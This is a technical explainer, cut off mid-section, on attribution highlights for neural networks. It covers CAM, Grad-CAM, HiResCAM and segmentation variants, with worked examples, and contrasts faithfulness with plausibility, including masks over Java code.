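# Highlighting the input behind a neural network's prediction, from Grad-CAM heatmaps to masks over source code

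## What a highlight says about a prediction

A neural network computes its predictions from a very large set of learned numbers, and a person cannot learn why an input led to a particular output by reading them. A widely used kind of explanation highlights the parts of the input, such as regions of an image or words of a text, that led to the prediction according to some calculation. Researchers developed these highlights for image classifiers and later applied them to models that read source code.

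*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computed which regions of a photograph of a dog and a cat supported the class "boxer", a breed of dog. It showed them as a layer of colour over the photograph, strongest on the dog. For the class "tiger cat", the colour was strongest on the cat.

A highlight can also mark part of a program. In *WheaCha*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) hid the name of a short Java method and had a neural network called seq-GNN guess it. The method fetches a list, checks a position against the list's length, inserts a new item, sends a notification and writes "Add item;" to a log. seq-GNN gave the name `addItem` a probability of 0.743, with `retQueue` next at 0.101. Wang and colleagues marked only the expression `mItems.add();` as the reason for the guess.

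The colours on the dog come from derivatives, while the mark in the Java method comes from experiments that removed pieces of the program. The two methods measure different things, and a reader cannot tell from the marks alone which method produced them.

### Terms

An image classifier produces one number per class, the class score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Most highlighting methods for classifiers use the score rather than the probability. A probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, which is why Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used scores when they generated images typical of a class. The gradient of a class score gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which the score changes when only that number changes slightly. Backpropagation, which also computes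 the gradients for training, computes all these rates in one backward pass through the network.

A convolutional layer slides small learned filters across its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. The grid keeps the layout of the image, so each position in it corresponds to a region of the image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) found that feature maps in the second layer of their network responded to corners and edges, some in the fourth to dog faces or birds' legs, and those in the fifth to entire objects.

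Models of text and code take their input as tokens, such as words, pieces of words, variable names and brackets. The model converts each token into a vector of numbers called an embedding. A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, updates each token's vector layer by layer with information from other tokens, and its attention weights set how much each of those tokens contributes. Code can also be represented as a syntax tree, which a parser builds from the program. Each statement is a branch and the expressions inside it are smaller branches, so a program analysis tool can cut out a whole statement cleanly.

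An attribution assigns a number to each part of an input, meant to measure how much that part contributed to one prediction. A heatmap, or saliency map, shows these numbers as colour over the input. A mask is coarser because it only marks each part as in the explanation or out of it.

### Early heatmaps, and masks

Occlusion is the easiest to picture of the early methods for image classifiers. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball stayed visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, so a strong activation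 is weak evidence of influence on the prediction. This method runs the network again for every position of the square. Simonyan and colleagues needed only one backward pass. They computed the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels and took the largest absolute value among the colour channels at each pixel. They note that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique for Bayesian classification in a 2010 paper. Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late convolutional layer by gradients, followed in 2016. Its heatmap for a photograph of a dog and a cat closely resembles the occlusion map and, according to Selvaraju and colleagues, takes orders of magnitude less computation.

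A threshold turns any heatmap into a mask, but the mask may show where an object is rather than which pixels the prediction depended on. In computer vision, a segmentation mask labels every pixel as part of an object or not. To build such masks from their gradient maps, Simonyan and colleagues took the pixels above the 95% quantile as samples of the object's colours and those below the 30% quantile as samples of the background, then let a colour-based segmentation algorithm assign the rest. They added the colour step because the gradient map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object. If the map highlights a dog's face, the finished mask can also cover fur of a similar colour, but this isn't evidence that the classifier used that fur. The method located objects fairly well for a network trained only on image labels. Boxes around the masks had a 46.4% error in the 2013 ImageNet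 localisation challenge, against 29.9% for the winner, which had fuller supervision.

By analogy, a segmentation mask over a program would label every token as in or out. The phrase describes the form of the result and is not an established name for a method. In the Java example, the tokens of `mItems.add();` are in and all others are out. Here too, the code that a programmer would consider central to the method may not be the code on which the model's guess depends.

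### Sensitivity, contribution, sufficiency

A highlight on part of an input can mean that a slight change to that part would change the prediction's score. It can also mean that the part contributed a certain amount of the score, or that the part alone would yield the same prediction. People easily confuse these meanings, though for many inputs the confusion does no harm.

In a linear model with score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, the sensitivity to $x_1$ is the weight $w_1$. Measuring the contribution of $x_1$ requires a baseline, a neutral value that stands for the feature's absence. If the baseline is zero, the contribution is $w_1x_1$, so a black pixel with value zero and a large weight has high sensitivity but no contribution. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, lists the product of gradient and input as a separate method, and for a linear model that product equals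 this contribution. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) makes the same distinction between local methods, which measure the effect of tiny changes around the input, and global methods, which divide up the difference between the model's output at the input and at a baseline.

The readings differ even more for nonlinear models. One example, discussed in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020), is $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3). Another is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at the input (1, 1). Both outputs are 1, and the baseline is zero for every feature. The table shows two common measures of contribution. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along the path from baseline to input, and the Shapley value averages the effect of adding a feature over all orders of adding them.

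| Function and input | Feature | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Shapley value | Same output if kept alone? | Output changes if removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) | $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| | $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1) | $x_1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| | $x_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | no |

In the upper function, $x_2$ has a gradient of zero, but setting it to zero makes the output zero. In the lower one, both gradients are zero because the function has gone flat, although either feature alone would produce the full output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses this failure as an argument against plain gradients, because a feature can account for the whole difference from the baseline and still get an attribution of zero. A dog classifier that needs only the face or the body to reach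 its maximum score would behave like this, and its gradient heatmap would be dark over the entire dog.

The two measures of contribution also disagree with each other on $\min(x_1, x_2)$. They define contribution differently, so no further experiment on the function will settle which is right. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this family depends on such choices, including the baseline, which researchers have set to zeros, the average input or a blurred copy of the image. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

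Camburu and colleagues make the same point with a small hand-written model of film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 for "nice", otherwise 0.6 for "good", and otherwise 0. A review with "nice" and "very good" scores 0.9. The smallest set of words that yields 0.9 by itself is "very" and "good". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very", so "nice" ranks above "very" by Shapley value but is missing from the smallest set. Both explanations are correct, because "nice" played no part in the rule that produced the score but would have kept it at 0.7 if "good" had been absent. Camburu and colleagues recommend that people who propose a method state which kind of explanation it is meant to give, and they point out that having both gives a user more information than either alone.

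### Sufficient and necessary parts

A subset of an input is sufficient if keeping only that subset yields the same prediction, and necessary if removing it changes the prediction. In the table above, each feature of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ is necessary but not sufficient, while each feature of $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ is sufficient but not necessary.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines degrees of sufficiency and necessity. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output and $f_S(x)$ its average output when the features in $S$ keep their values and all others take random values from a reference distribution. Let $f_\emptyset$ be the average when no feature keeps its value. Then $S$ is sufficient within a tolerance $\epsilon$ if $f_S(x)$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $f(x)$. It is necessary within $\epsilon$ if the average output when only the features in $S$ take random values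 lies within $\epsilon$ of $f_\emptyset$. This is stricter than the everyday notion of necessity, because removing $S$ must bring the output close to $f_\emptyset$, not just change it. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) instead grades necessity by how often changing one feature alone changes the prediction, and tests sufficiency by holding that feature fixed while the rest vary.

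A sufficient part $S$ and a necessary part $N$ must overlap if $S$ stays sufficient whatever one adds to it and $f(x)$ and $f_\emptyset$ are more than $2\epsilon$ apart. Suppose they shared no feature. Removing $N$ would leave $S$ in place, so the output would stay within $\epsilon$ of $f(x)$. But $N$ is necessary, so the same output would also lie within $\epsilon$ of $f_\emptyset$. Then $f(x)$ and $f_\emptyset$ would be at most $2\epsilon$ apart, which contradicts the assumption.

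The Java method violates the condition. seq-GNN still predicts `addItem` when given only `log("Add item;");` or only `mItems.add();`. Removing the log statement from the full method hardly changes the probabilities of the five leading names, but removing `mItems.add();` changes the prediction to `retQueue`, even though the log statement is still there. So the log statement is sufficient on its own but stops being sufficient when other code surrounds it. Wang and colleagues conclude that sufficiency alone is a poor criterion for an explanation, and they accept only parts that are sufficient, necessary and as short as possible. Their example supports their point about sufficiency well, but requiring necessity also has a drawback. When either of two parts is enough, as in $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, neither is necessary, and only the two together pass both tests.

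All of these tests depend on how the model handles an incomplete input. A photograph reduced to a dog's face on a grey background, or a program reduced to one function call, may be out of distribution (unlike anything in the training data), so the model's output on it may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A highlight can be wrong about the model and still look right to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model uses, from plausibility, the degree to which it convinces people. Researchers usually measure a highlight's plausibility by how well it agrees with what a person would have marked. *ERASER* (2019) makes that comparison possible with a collection of language datasets in which human annotators marked the passages that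 support each answer. High agreement with these annotations is evidence of plausibility, but a faithful highlight should show low agreement when the model reaches the right answer through a spurious cue.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether a highlight matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model. Checking whether users make better decisions does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning. The danger is greatest when someone acts on the explanation, such as a judge who reads the reasons given for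 a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

They also point out that faithful heatmaps depend on the assumption that some parts of an input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Even a function as simple as $\min(x_1, x_2)$ violates this assumption. Partly for this reason, they expect no method to be faithful everywhere, and they call for judging how faithful a method is on particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Later results support measuring the qualities separately. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, compared several forms of highlight and found that highlighting pairs of text spans traded off one common measure of faithfulness against agreement with human annotators. In another of her experiments, token highlights that scored well on faithfulness were not necessarily good indicators of whether a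 model had used the context supplied to it.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more practical criterion, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The observer sees a question and the model's answer, then guesses the model's answer to a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the observer's gain in accuracy divided by the largest possible gain, so an improvement from 70% to 79% scores 0.3. Across 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' written explanations of their own answers scored between 0.11 and 0.37. About 5 to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers, themselves language models, guessed wrong.

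Mayne and colleagues did not test heatmaps or masks, but their criterion also applies to them. An observer who sees `mItems.add();` highlighted, and knows that the highlight marks a necessary part, will correctly expect the prediction to change when that call is removed. An observer who sees the log statement highlighted, and takes this to mean that the predicted name will stay the same as long as that line remains, will expect `addItem` for the program without the call. For that program, seq-GNN predicts `retQueue`.

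## How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM works only for networks whose last few layers have a particular form. In those networks, the heatmap is the class score with its terms added in a different order, so its colours are easy to interpret.

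### Class activation mapping

Many older image classifiers end in fully connected layers, where every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. These layers discard the layout of the image. Zhou and colleagues replaced them in well-known classifiers with two simpler steps. First, global average pooling reduces each feature map of the last convolutional layer to its average activation. Then a linear layer computes a weighted sum of these averages for each class, using weights specific to that class.

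Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of positions in the map, and $w^c_k$ the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. The class score is

$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The right-hand side adds the same terms position by position instead of map by map. The bracket has one value for each position, and these values are the CAM heatmap:

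$$L^c_{\text{CAM}}(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The average of the heatmap is therefore the class score. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a plain sum, so their heatmap adds up to the score.) Each value, divided by $Z$, is the contribution of one position in the last feature maps, in the sense of the linear model discussed earlier, with an activation of zero as the baseline. It is not the contribution of a pixel, because the activation at each position depends on a whole region of the image, its receptive field, which is usually much larger than the patch that the heatmap colours for it.

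Zhou and colleagues enlarged the heatmap to the size of the image for display. For a photograph of a domed building, the heatmap for "dome" was strongest on the round upper part and the heatmap for "palace" on the flat part below.

To explain an existing network with CAM, one must first change and retrain it, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. The last feature maps of GoogLeNet, one of the classifiers Zhou and colleagues used, are only 7×7. When they removed some of its later layers to get 14×14 maps, the top-1 classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%, but the top-5 localisation error fell from 49.34% to 43.00%. In the top-5 localisation test, the network may name five classes and draw a box for each.

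### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM takes its weights from gradients instead of from a special final layer, so it needs no retraining. The user chooses a class and a convolutional layer, usually the last one. A forward pass through the network gives the feature maps of that layer and the class score before the softmax. Backpropagation from the score then gives the gradient with respect to every activation in the layer. Selvaraju and colleagues average these gradients over all positions of a feature map to get one weight per map:

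$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" calls this weight a partial linearisation of the part of the network between the chosen layer and the score. The linearisation treats that part as if an extra unit of activation in map $k$ always changed the score by the same amount, wherever in the image it occurred and however active the map already was.

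The next step multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds up the results. ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone, then gives the heatmap:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

The heatmap starts as a small grid of values. The software rescales these values to run from 0 to 1, enlarges the grid by interpolation and lays it over the image as colour.

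In a network with CAM's architecture, Grad-CAM and CAM give the same map apart from ReLU and a constant factor. The score for class $c$ includes each activation $A^k_{ij}$ multiplied by $w^c_k/Z$, so the gradient is $w^c_k/Z$ at every position, and averaging gives $\alpha^c_k = w^c_k/Z$. Before ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the CAM map divided by $Z$, and rescaling for display removes that constant. GoogLeNet already ends in average pooling and one linear layer, and Selvaraju and colleagues report identical localisation errors for the two methods on that network.

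In other architectures, the gradient can vary across positions in a feature map, and Grad-CAM's averaging discards this variation. A later method, HiResCAM, keeps it by multiplying each activation by its own gradient.

The score $y^c$ can belong to an output other than a class. Selvaraju and colleagues also used the log probability of a caption and the score of an answer to a question about a picture. When one model was asked the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap, the heatmap highlighted the lower red part for the answer "red" and the cap for the answer "yellow".

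### A 2×2 example

Suppose the chosen layer has two channels and each feature map has four positions:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The network ends as CAM requires, with output weights of 3 and −1 after pooling. Both maps have an average of 0.5, so the class score is $3 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 0.5 = 1$. The gradient is $3/4 = 0.75$ at every position of channel 1 and $-1/4 = -0.25$ at every position of channel 2, and these are also the channel weights. The weighted sum and the final map are

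$$0.75\,A^1 - 0.25\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}}\; \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

ReLU removes the evidence against the class from the map. The activation at bottom right lowers the score by 0.5, but in the final map that corner looks the same as the top right and bottom left, where neither channel is active. The values add up to 1, the class score, before ReLU and to 1.5 after it. According to *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025), the contributions in a map of this family should add up to the class score, and ReLU breaks that property whenever it removes a negative value.

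Rescaling also hides how strong the evidence is. The top left corner becomes 1 whether its value was 1.5 or 0.015, so a class with hardly any evidence can get a heatmap as bright as the predicted class's.

Selvaraju and colleagues apply ReLU because they want only the features that raise the score, and they expect negative positions to belong to other objects in the image. To show the evidence against a class, they suggest reversing the sign of the gradients. In the example, this gives 0.5 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere.

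Selvaraju and colleagues also tested the choice of ReLU by drawing boxes around objects from the heatmaps. Leaving out ReLU raised the top-1 localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is good evidence that ReLU helps to find objects, but it doesn't show that the negative values were irrelevant to the prediction. Another variant, which took the absolute value of each gradient, had a slightly lower error than standard Grad-CAM (58.19%), yet in the 2×2 example it would colour the bottom right corner as support for the class when that corner lowers the score. They note that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the test hardly penalises a heatmap for mixing up evidence for different classes.

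### The choice of layer, and fine detail

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to object parts while its grid keeps the layout of the image. As they moved to earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, two standard classifiers, the heatmaps for "tiger cat" fitted the cat less well. In a 200-layer network, the heatmap changed little between most neighbouring layers but a lot where the network shrinks its grid, and the maps from earlier stages no longer picked out the animal.

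One possible reason Grad-CAM produces poor maps from early layers is that it gives each filter a single weight for the entire image. In an image containing a dog, a cat and a sofa, an early filter may respond to edges of a certain direction, which occur on all three. Grad-CAM cannot weight the filter's response to edges on the cat more heavily than its response to edges on the sofa. So a poor map from an early layer doesn't necessarily mean that the layer's activations on the cat were unimportant.

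The drawback of the last layer is its coarse grid. In VGG-16 the grid is 14×14, so each value covers a 16×16-pixel square of a 224×224-pixel input. Interpolation smooths the colours between these values but adds no information. Selvaraju and colleagues suspect that the coarse grid is why their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles in one photograph. In another, the map covered people's faces but not their clothes, perhaps because the faces were the most distinctive part.

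Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying the enlarged heatmap, pixel by pixel, with the output of Guided Backpropagation, which computes gradients with respect to the pixels but sets negative gradients to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU. The product for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes and pointed ears and leaves out the dog.

The detail in the product does not establish why the network chose "tiger cat" over some other cat. Selvaraju and colleagues found the Guided Backpropagation images for "boxer" and "tiger cat" indistinguishable, with both animals visible in each. Only the coarse Grad-CAM factor depends noticeably on the class. The stripes appear in the product because they are visible in the Guided Backpropagation image, which is much the same for every class, and lie inside the region that Grad-CAM highlighted. The network may well have used the stripes, but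 the product would look similar if the network had used only the shape of the head.

### Evidence from the original experiments

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether the heatmaps locate objects and agree with occlusion, and whether people can interpret them. The table gives their main results. The localisation errors were measured on ImageNet with the same VGG-16 network for every method except CAM, which needed a modified one. c-MWP passes probabilities rather than gradients backwards through the network.

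| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | People identify the class | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradients | 61.12% | 51.46% | | |
| c-MWP | 70.92% | 63.04% | | 0.220 |
| CAM | 57.20% | 45.14% | | 0.208 |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | | 0.254 |
| Guided Backpropagation | | | 44.44% | 0.168 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | | | 61.23% | 0.261 |

For localisation, a box was drawn around the largest connected region where the Grad-CAM map exceeded 15% of its maximum. An answer counts only if both the label and the box are right, so a more accurate classifier has an advantage even if its heatmaps are no better. The unmodified VGG-16 had a classification error of 30.38%, against 33.40% for the version with CAM's architecture. Among the images each network classified correctly, the top-1 figures imply that the box was right for about 62% with Grad-CAM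 and 64% with CAM. Grad-CAM's small lead over CAM in the table therefore comes from the accuracy CAM loses by changing the architecture, not from better heatmaps. Grad-CAM's lead over pixel gradients is better evidence about the heatmaps because both methods used the same network.

Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM maps as starting points for training a segmentation network with only image labels. The resulting masks had an intersection over union of 49.6 on the PASCAL VOC 2012 images, compared with 44.6 with CAM maps. Intersection over union is the area shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the total area they cover. As in the box test, a heatmap can score well by covering the object, whether or not the classifier relied on that object.

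In the first human study, 43 online workers saw visualisations of photographs that each contained two kinds of object. Without seeing the photographs, they chose which of the two each visualisation depicted. The study used 90 pairs of image and class, and each visualisation received nine ratings. Workers chose correctly in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. Guessing would give 50%, so Guided Backpropagation did no better than chance and Guided Grad-CAM did only moderately better.

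The second study compared two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, on images that both had classified correctly. Fifty-four workers looked at the visualisations and rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2 where positive numbers favour VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. So people could pick the better network from its highlights, but they could do this nearly as well with the older method. We also can't tell from this study whether a highlight reflects a better model or merely looks more sensible.

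The comparison with occlusion comes closest to testing faithfulness. Selvaraju and colleagues measured how covering each patch of an image affected the class score, then computed the rank correlation between those effects and the heatmap's intensity at each patch. A rank correlation is 1 if both methods rank the patches the same way and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Over 2,510 images from the PASCAL 2007 collection, Grad-CAM averaged 0.254 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.261, compared with 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. The researchers conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model than earlier methods.

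The ranking supports that conclusion, but the correlations are weak. If the coefficient is Spearman's, a value of 0.254 means that one ranking accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. A Grad-CAM map is therefore a poor predictor of which patches matter most when covered. The two maps evidently don't usually resemble each other as closely as they do for the photograph of the dog and the cat.

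Occlusion itself may cause some of the disagreement. Its result depends on the size of the patch, and Selvaraju and colleagues used 35×35 pixels in their illustrations as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. A covered image is also out of distribution, and large areas of background may have effects so small that their order is mostly noise. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that Grad-CAM is wrong, but it leaves the claim of faithfulness with little support. The agreement also varies between models. For a network that answers questions about pictures, the correlation was 0.60 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 for Guided Backpropagation, so a result for one network doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

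Two demonstrations in the same paper suggest uses for the heatmaps. In one, Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network reached only 82% accuracy on a gender-balanced test set, and the heatmaps highlighted faces and hair. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images constant, accuracy rose to 90%, and in their examples the heatmaps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. The first heatmaps suggested that the network was relying on gender, and the improvement after retraining supports that guess. It is weaker support for the heatmaps themselves, since counting the men and women in the training images would have suggested the same fix.

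The other demonstration used an adversarial image, a photograph with changes too slight to see that cause a wrong prediction. VGG-16 gave the altered photograph of the dog and cat a probability above 0.9999 for "airliner" and about $10^{-20}$ for "boxer". The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still lay on the dog, while the map for "airliner" seemed to highlight the background. Selvaraju and colleagues take this as a sign that Grad-CAM is fairly robust to such changes. That behavior is useful for finding the dog, but it also means that a bright, well-placed heatmap for a class is no evidence that the network predicted that class.

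### Explaining a segmentation network

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, for instance as road, sky or tree, so its output is a set of masks. *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers, 2020) introduces Seg-Grad-CAM, which adapts Grad-CAM to these networks. Seg-Grad-CAM explains a mask with a heatmap, whereas a yes/no mask over a program is itself the explanation.

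The network produces a score $y^c_{ij}$ for each pixel and class. Seg-Grad-CAM picks a set of pixels $M$ and replaces the class score in the Grad-CAM formula with the sum

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in M} y^c_{ij}.$$

The set of pixels can be a single pixel, one object or the whole image, and the remaining steps stay the same. Vinogradova and colleagues tried this on street scenes with U-Net, a network that first shrinks its feature maps and then enlarges them again. The layers with the smallest maps gave the most informative heatmaps. When they used all pixels for the class "sky", the heatmap was strongest on a tree. They suggest that the tree may help the network recognise the sky next to it, but they had not yet tested the method quantitatively.

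The method has trouble explaining a small region. $M$ affects only the weights of the feature maps, and each weight applies to its entire map. As Vinogradova and colleagues acknowledge, the heatmap for one pixel can therefore colour places outside that pixel's receptive field, which cannot have affected its label. *Seg-XRes-CAM* (Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau, 2023) corrects this by pooling the gradients over small windows, so that a map can have different weights in different places. Its heatmaps stayed closer to the chosen region and looked more like those of a method that runs the network on 2,000 randomly masked copies of the image. The evidence is mostly a visual comparison of a few images, and Hasany and colleagues warn that the highlighted area is often too small to produce the prediction by itself. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024)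 proposes a similar correction that uses the gradient at each position without pooling.

Medical researchers still use the simpler form. *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) sets $M$ to the area that the network labelled as a polyp, and claims that this makes the heatmap highlight regions that led to the segmentation rather than background artefacts. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because the weights apply everywhere in the image, including the background. The paper also takes its feature maps from the end of the network. Vinogradova and colleagues had found that heatmaps from there resemble the output mask, so a heatmap that covers the polyp may be little more than a blurred copy of the prediction.

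*A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to brain tumours in three-dimensional scans. It computes a heatmap for each block of the scan, rescales each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, and joins the heatmaps into one volume. The strongest point in every block therefore has the value 1, even in a block with almost no evidence of a tumour, so a reader cannot compare intensities between blocks.

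## When Grad-CAM highlights regions the model does not use

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of its gradients over all positions. If the gradients vary, this average can be wrong for many positions. The heatmap may then highlight a region that lowered the class score or had no effect on it.

Suppose a feature map has two positions, both with an activation of 4, and the gradient of the class score is 1 at the first position and −0.2 at the second. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.4 and multiplies both activations by that, so both positions get 1.6 and the same colour. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives 4 and −0.8. If the rest of the network is linear, these are the true contributions relative to a baseline of zero activation. The second position therefore lowered the score, although Grad-CAM shows it as raising the score. ReLU doesn't correct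 this error, because the value is already positive before ReLU is applied. Checking the total doesn't reveal it here either, because both maps add up to 3.2.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, describe the fault more generally. Within one feature map, Grad-CAM can only keep the pattern of activations or reverse the sign of the whole pattern. It cannot strengthen one part of the map or reverse one part alone, even when the gradients call for it. Their method, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging:

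$$L^c_{\text{HiResCAM}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. The software then applies ReLU, rescales the map and enlarges it, as with Grad-CAM. HiResCAM needs the same forward and backward pass, so the correction adds almost no computation.

### Where HiResCAM's guarantee holds

Suppose the last convolutional layer feeds directly into exactly one fully connected layer. The class score is then

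$$y^c = \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_{kij} A^k_{ij} + b^c,$$

with a separate weight for every position in every feature map and a constant $b^c$. The gradient with respect to each activation is its weight. HiResCAM's value at position $(i,j)$ is therefore the inner sum, which is everything that position adds to the score, and the map as a whole adds up to $y^c - b^c$. This is the basis for Draelos and Carin's guarantee that HiResCAM highlights only locations that increased the score. Whether the guarantee holds, and whether it gives HiResCAM any advantage over Grad-CAM, depends on how the network ends.

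| Network and layer | Guarantee for HiResCAM | Grad-CAM compared with HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, then one linear layer (ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet), at the last convolutional layer | yes | identical |
| One fully connected layer without pooling, at the last convolutional layer | yes | can differ |
| Several fully connected layers (VGG-16, AlexNet), or an earlier layer of any network | no | can differ |

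The first row is CAM's architecture, where the gradient doesn't vary within a feature map. Many popular classifiers use it, so the fault does not arise in them at the layer people usually choose. But Grad-CAM's main localisation tests used VGG-16, which belongs in the third row.

The classifier MobileNetV2, in its standard form, ends in average pooling and one linear layer, so the proof implies that the two methods' maps would agree at its last convolutional layer whatever the size of the grid. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) found strikingly similar maps at that layer, but attributed the similarity to the small 7×7 grid.

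In the third row, the gradient describes only the effect of a small change, and the product of activation and gradient need not equal the contribution. In the earlier example of $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, the product is zero for both features because the gradient is zero. Draelos and Carin acknowledge this limit and know of no gradient method that gives class-specific maps with such a guarantee for every convolutional network. People still use HiResCAM on networks that its guarantee does not cover. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a paper on monitoring wildlife from aerial images, applies it to Faster R-CNN, an object detector with many further layers between the chosen feature maps and the output. HiResCAM still avoids the averaging error there, but the proof does not establish whether the map is right.

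Multiplying position by position isn't enough for the guarantee, either. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes two methods similar to HiResCAM. One applies ReLU to the products in each feature map before adding the maps, and the other, LayerCAM, sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying. Suppose one channel adds 3 to the score at some position and another subtracts 5. HiResCAM gives −2, which the final ReLU sets to zero. If the activations are positive, the other two methods both give 3, so they highlight a position that lowered the score overall.

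Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to positions in the last feature maps rather than to pixels, and it does not identify which property of the image mattered at those positions. In *TextCAM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two linear classifiers on top of the same image network, one to tell cubes from balls and one to tell red from blue. In their two example images, the Grad-CAM maps for shape and colour were nearly identical, because both properties belong to the same object.

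### Experiments on photographs and scans

To compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on trained networks, Draelos and Carin altered a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in one fully connected layer without pooling, because the two methods would have produced the same maps on the unaltered networks. They trained both networks on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object, and measured how far each map lay from the locations the model had used. The average distance for HiResCAM was 0 for every class, while for Grad-CAM it ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes.

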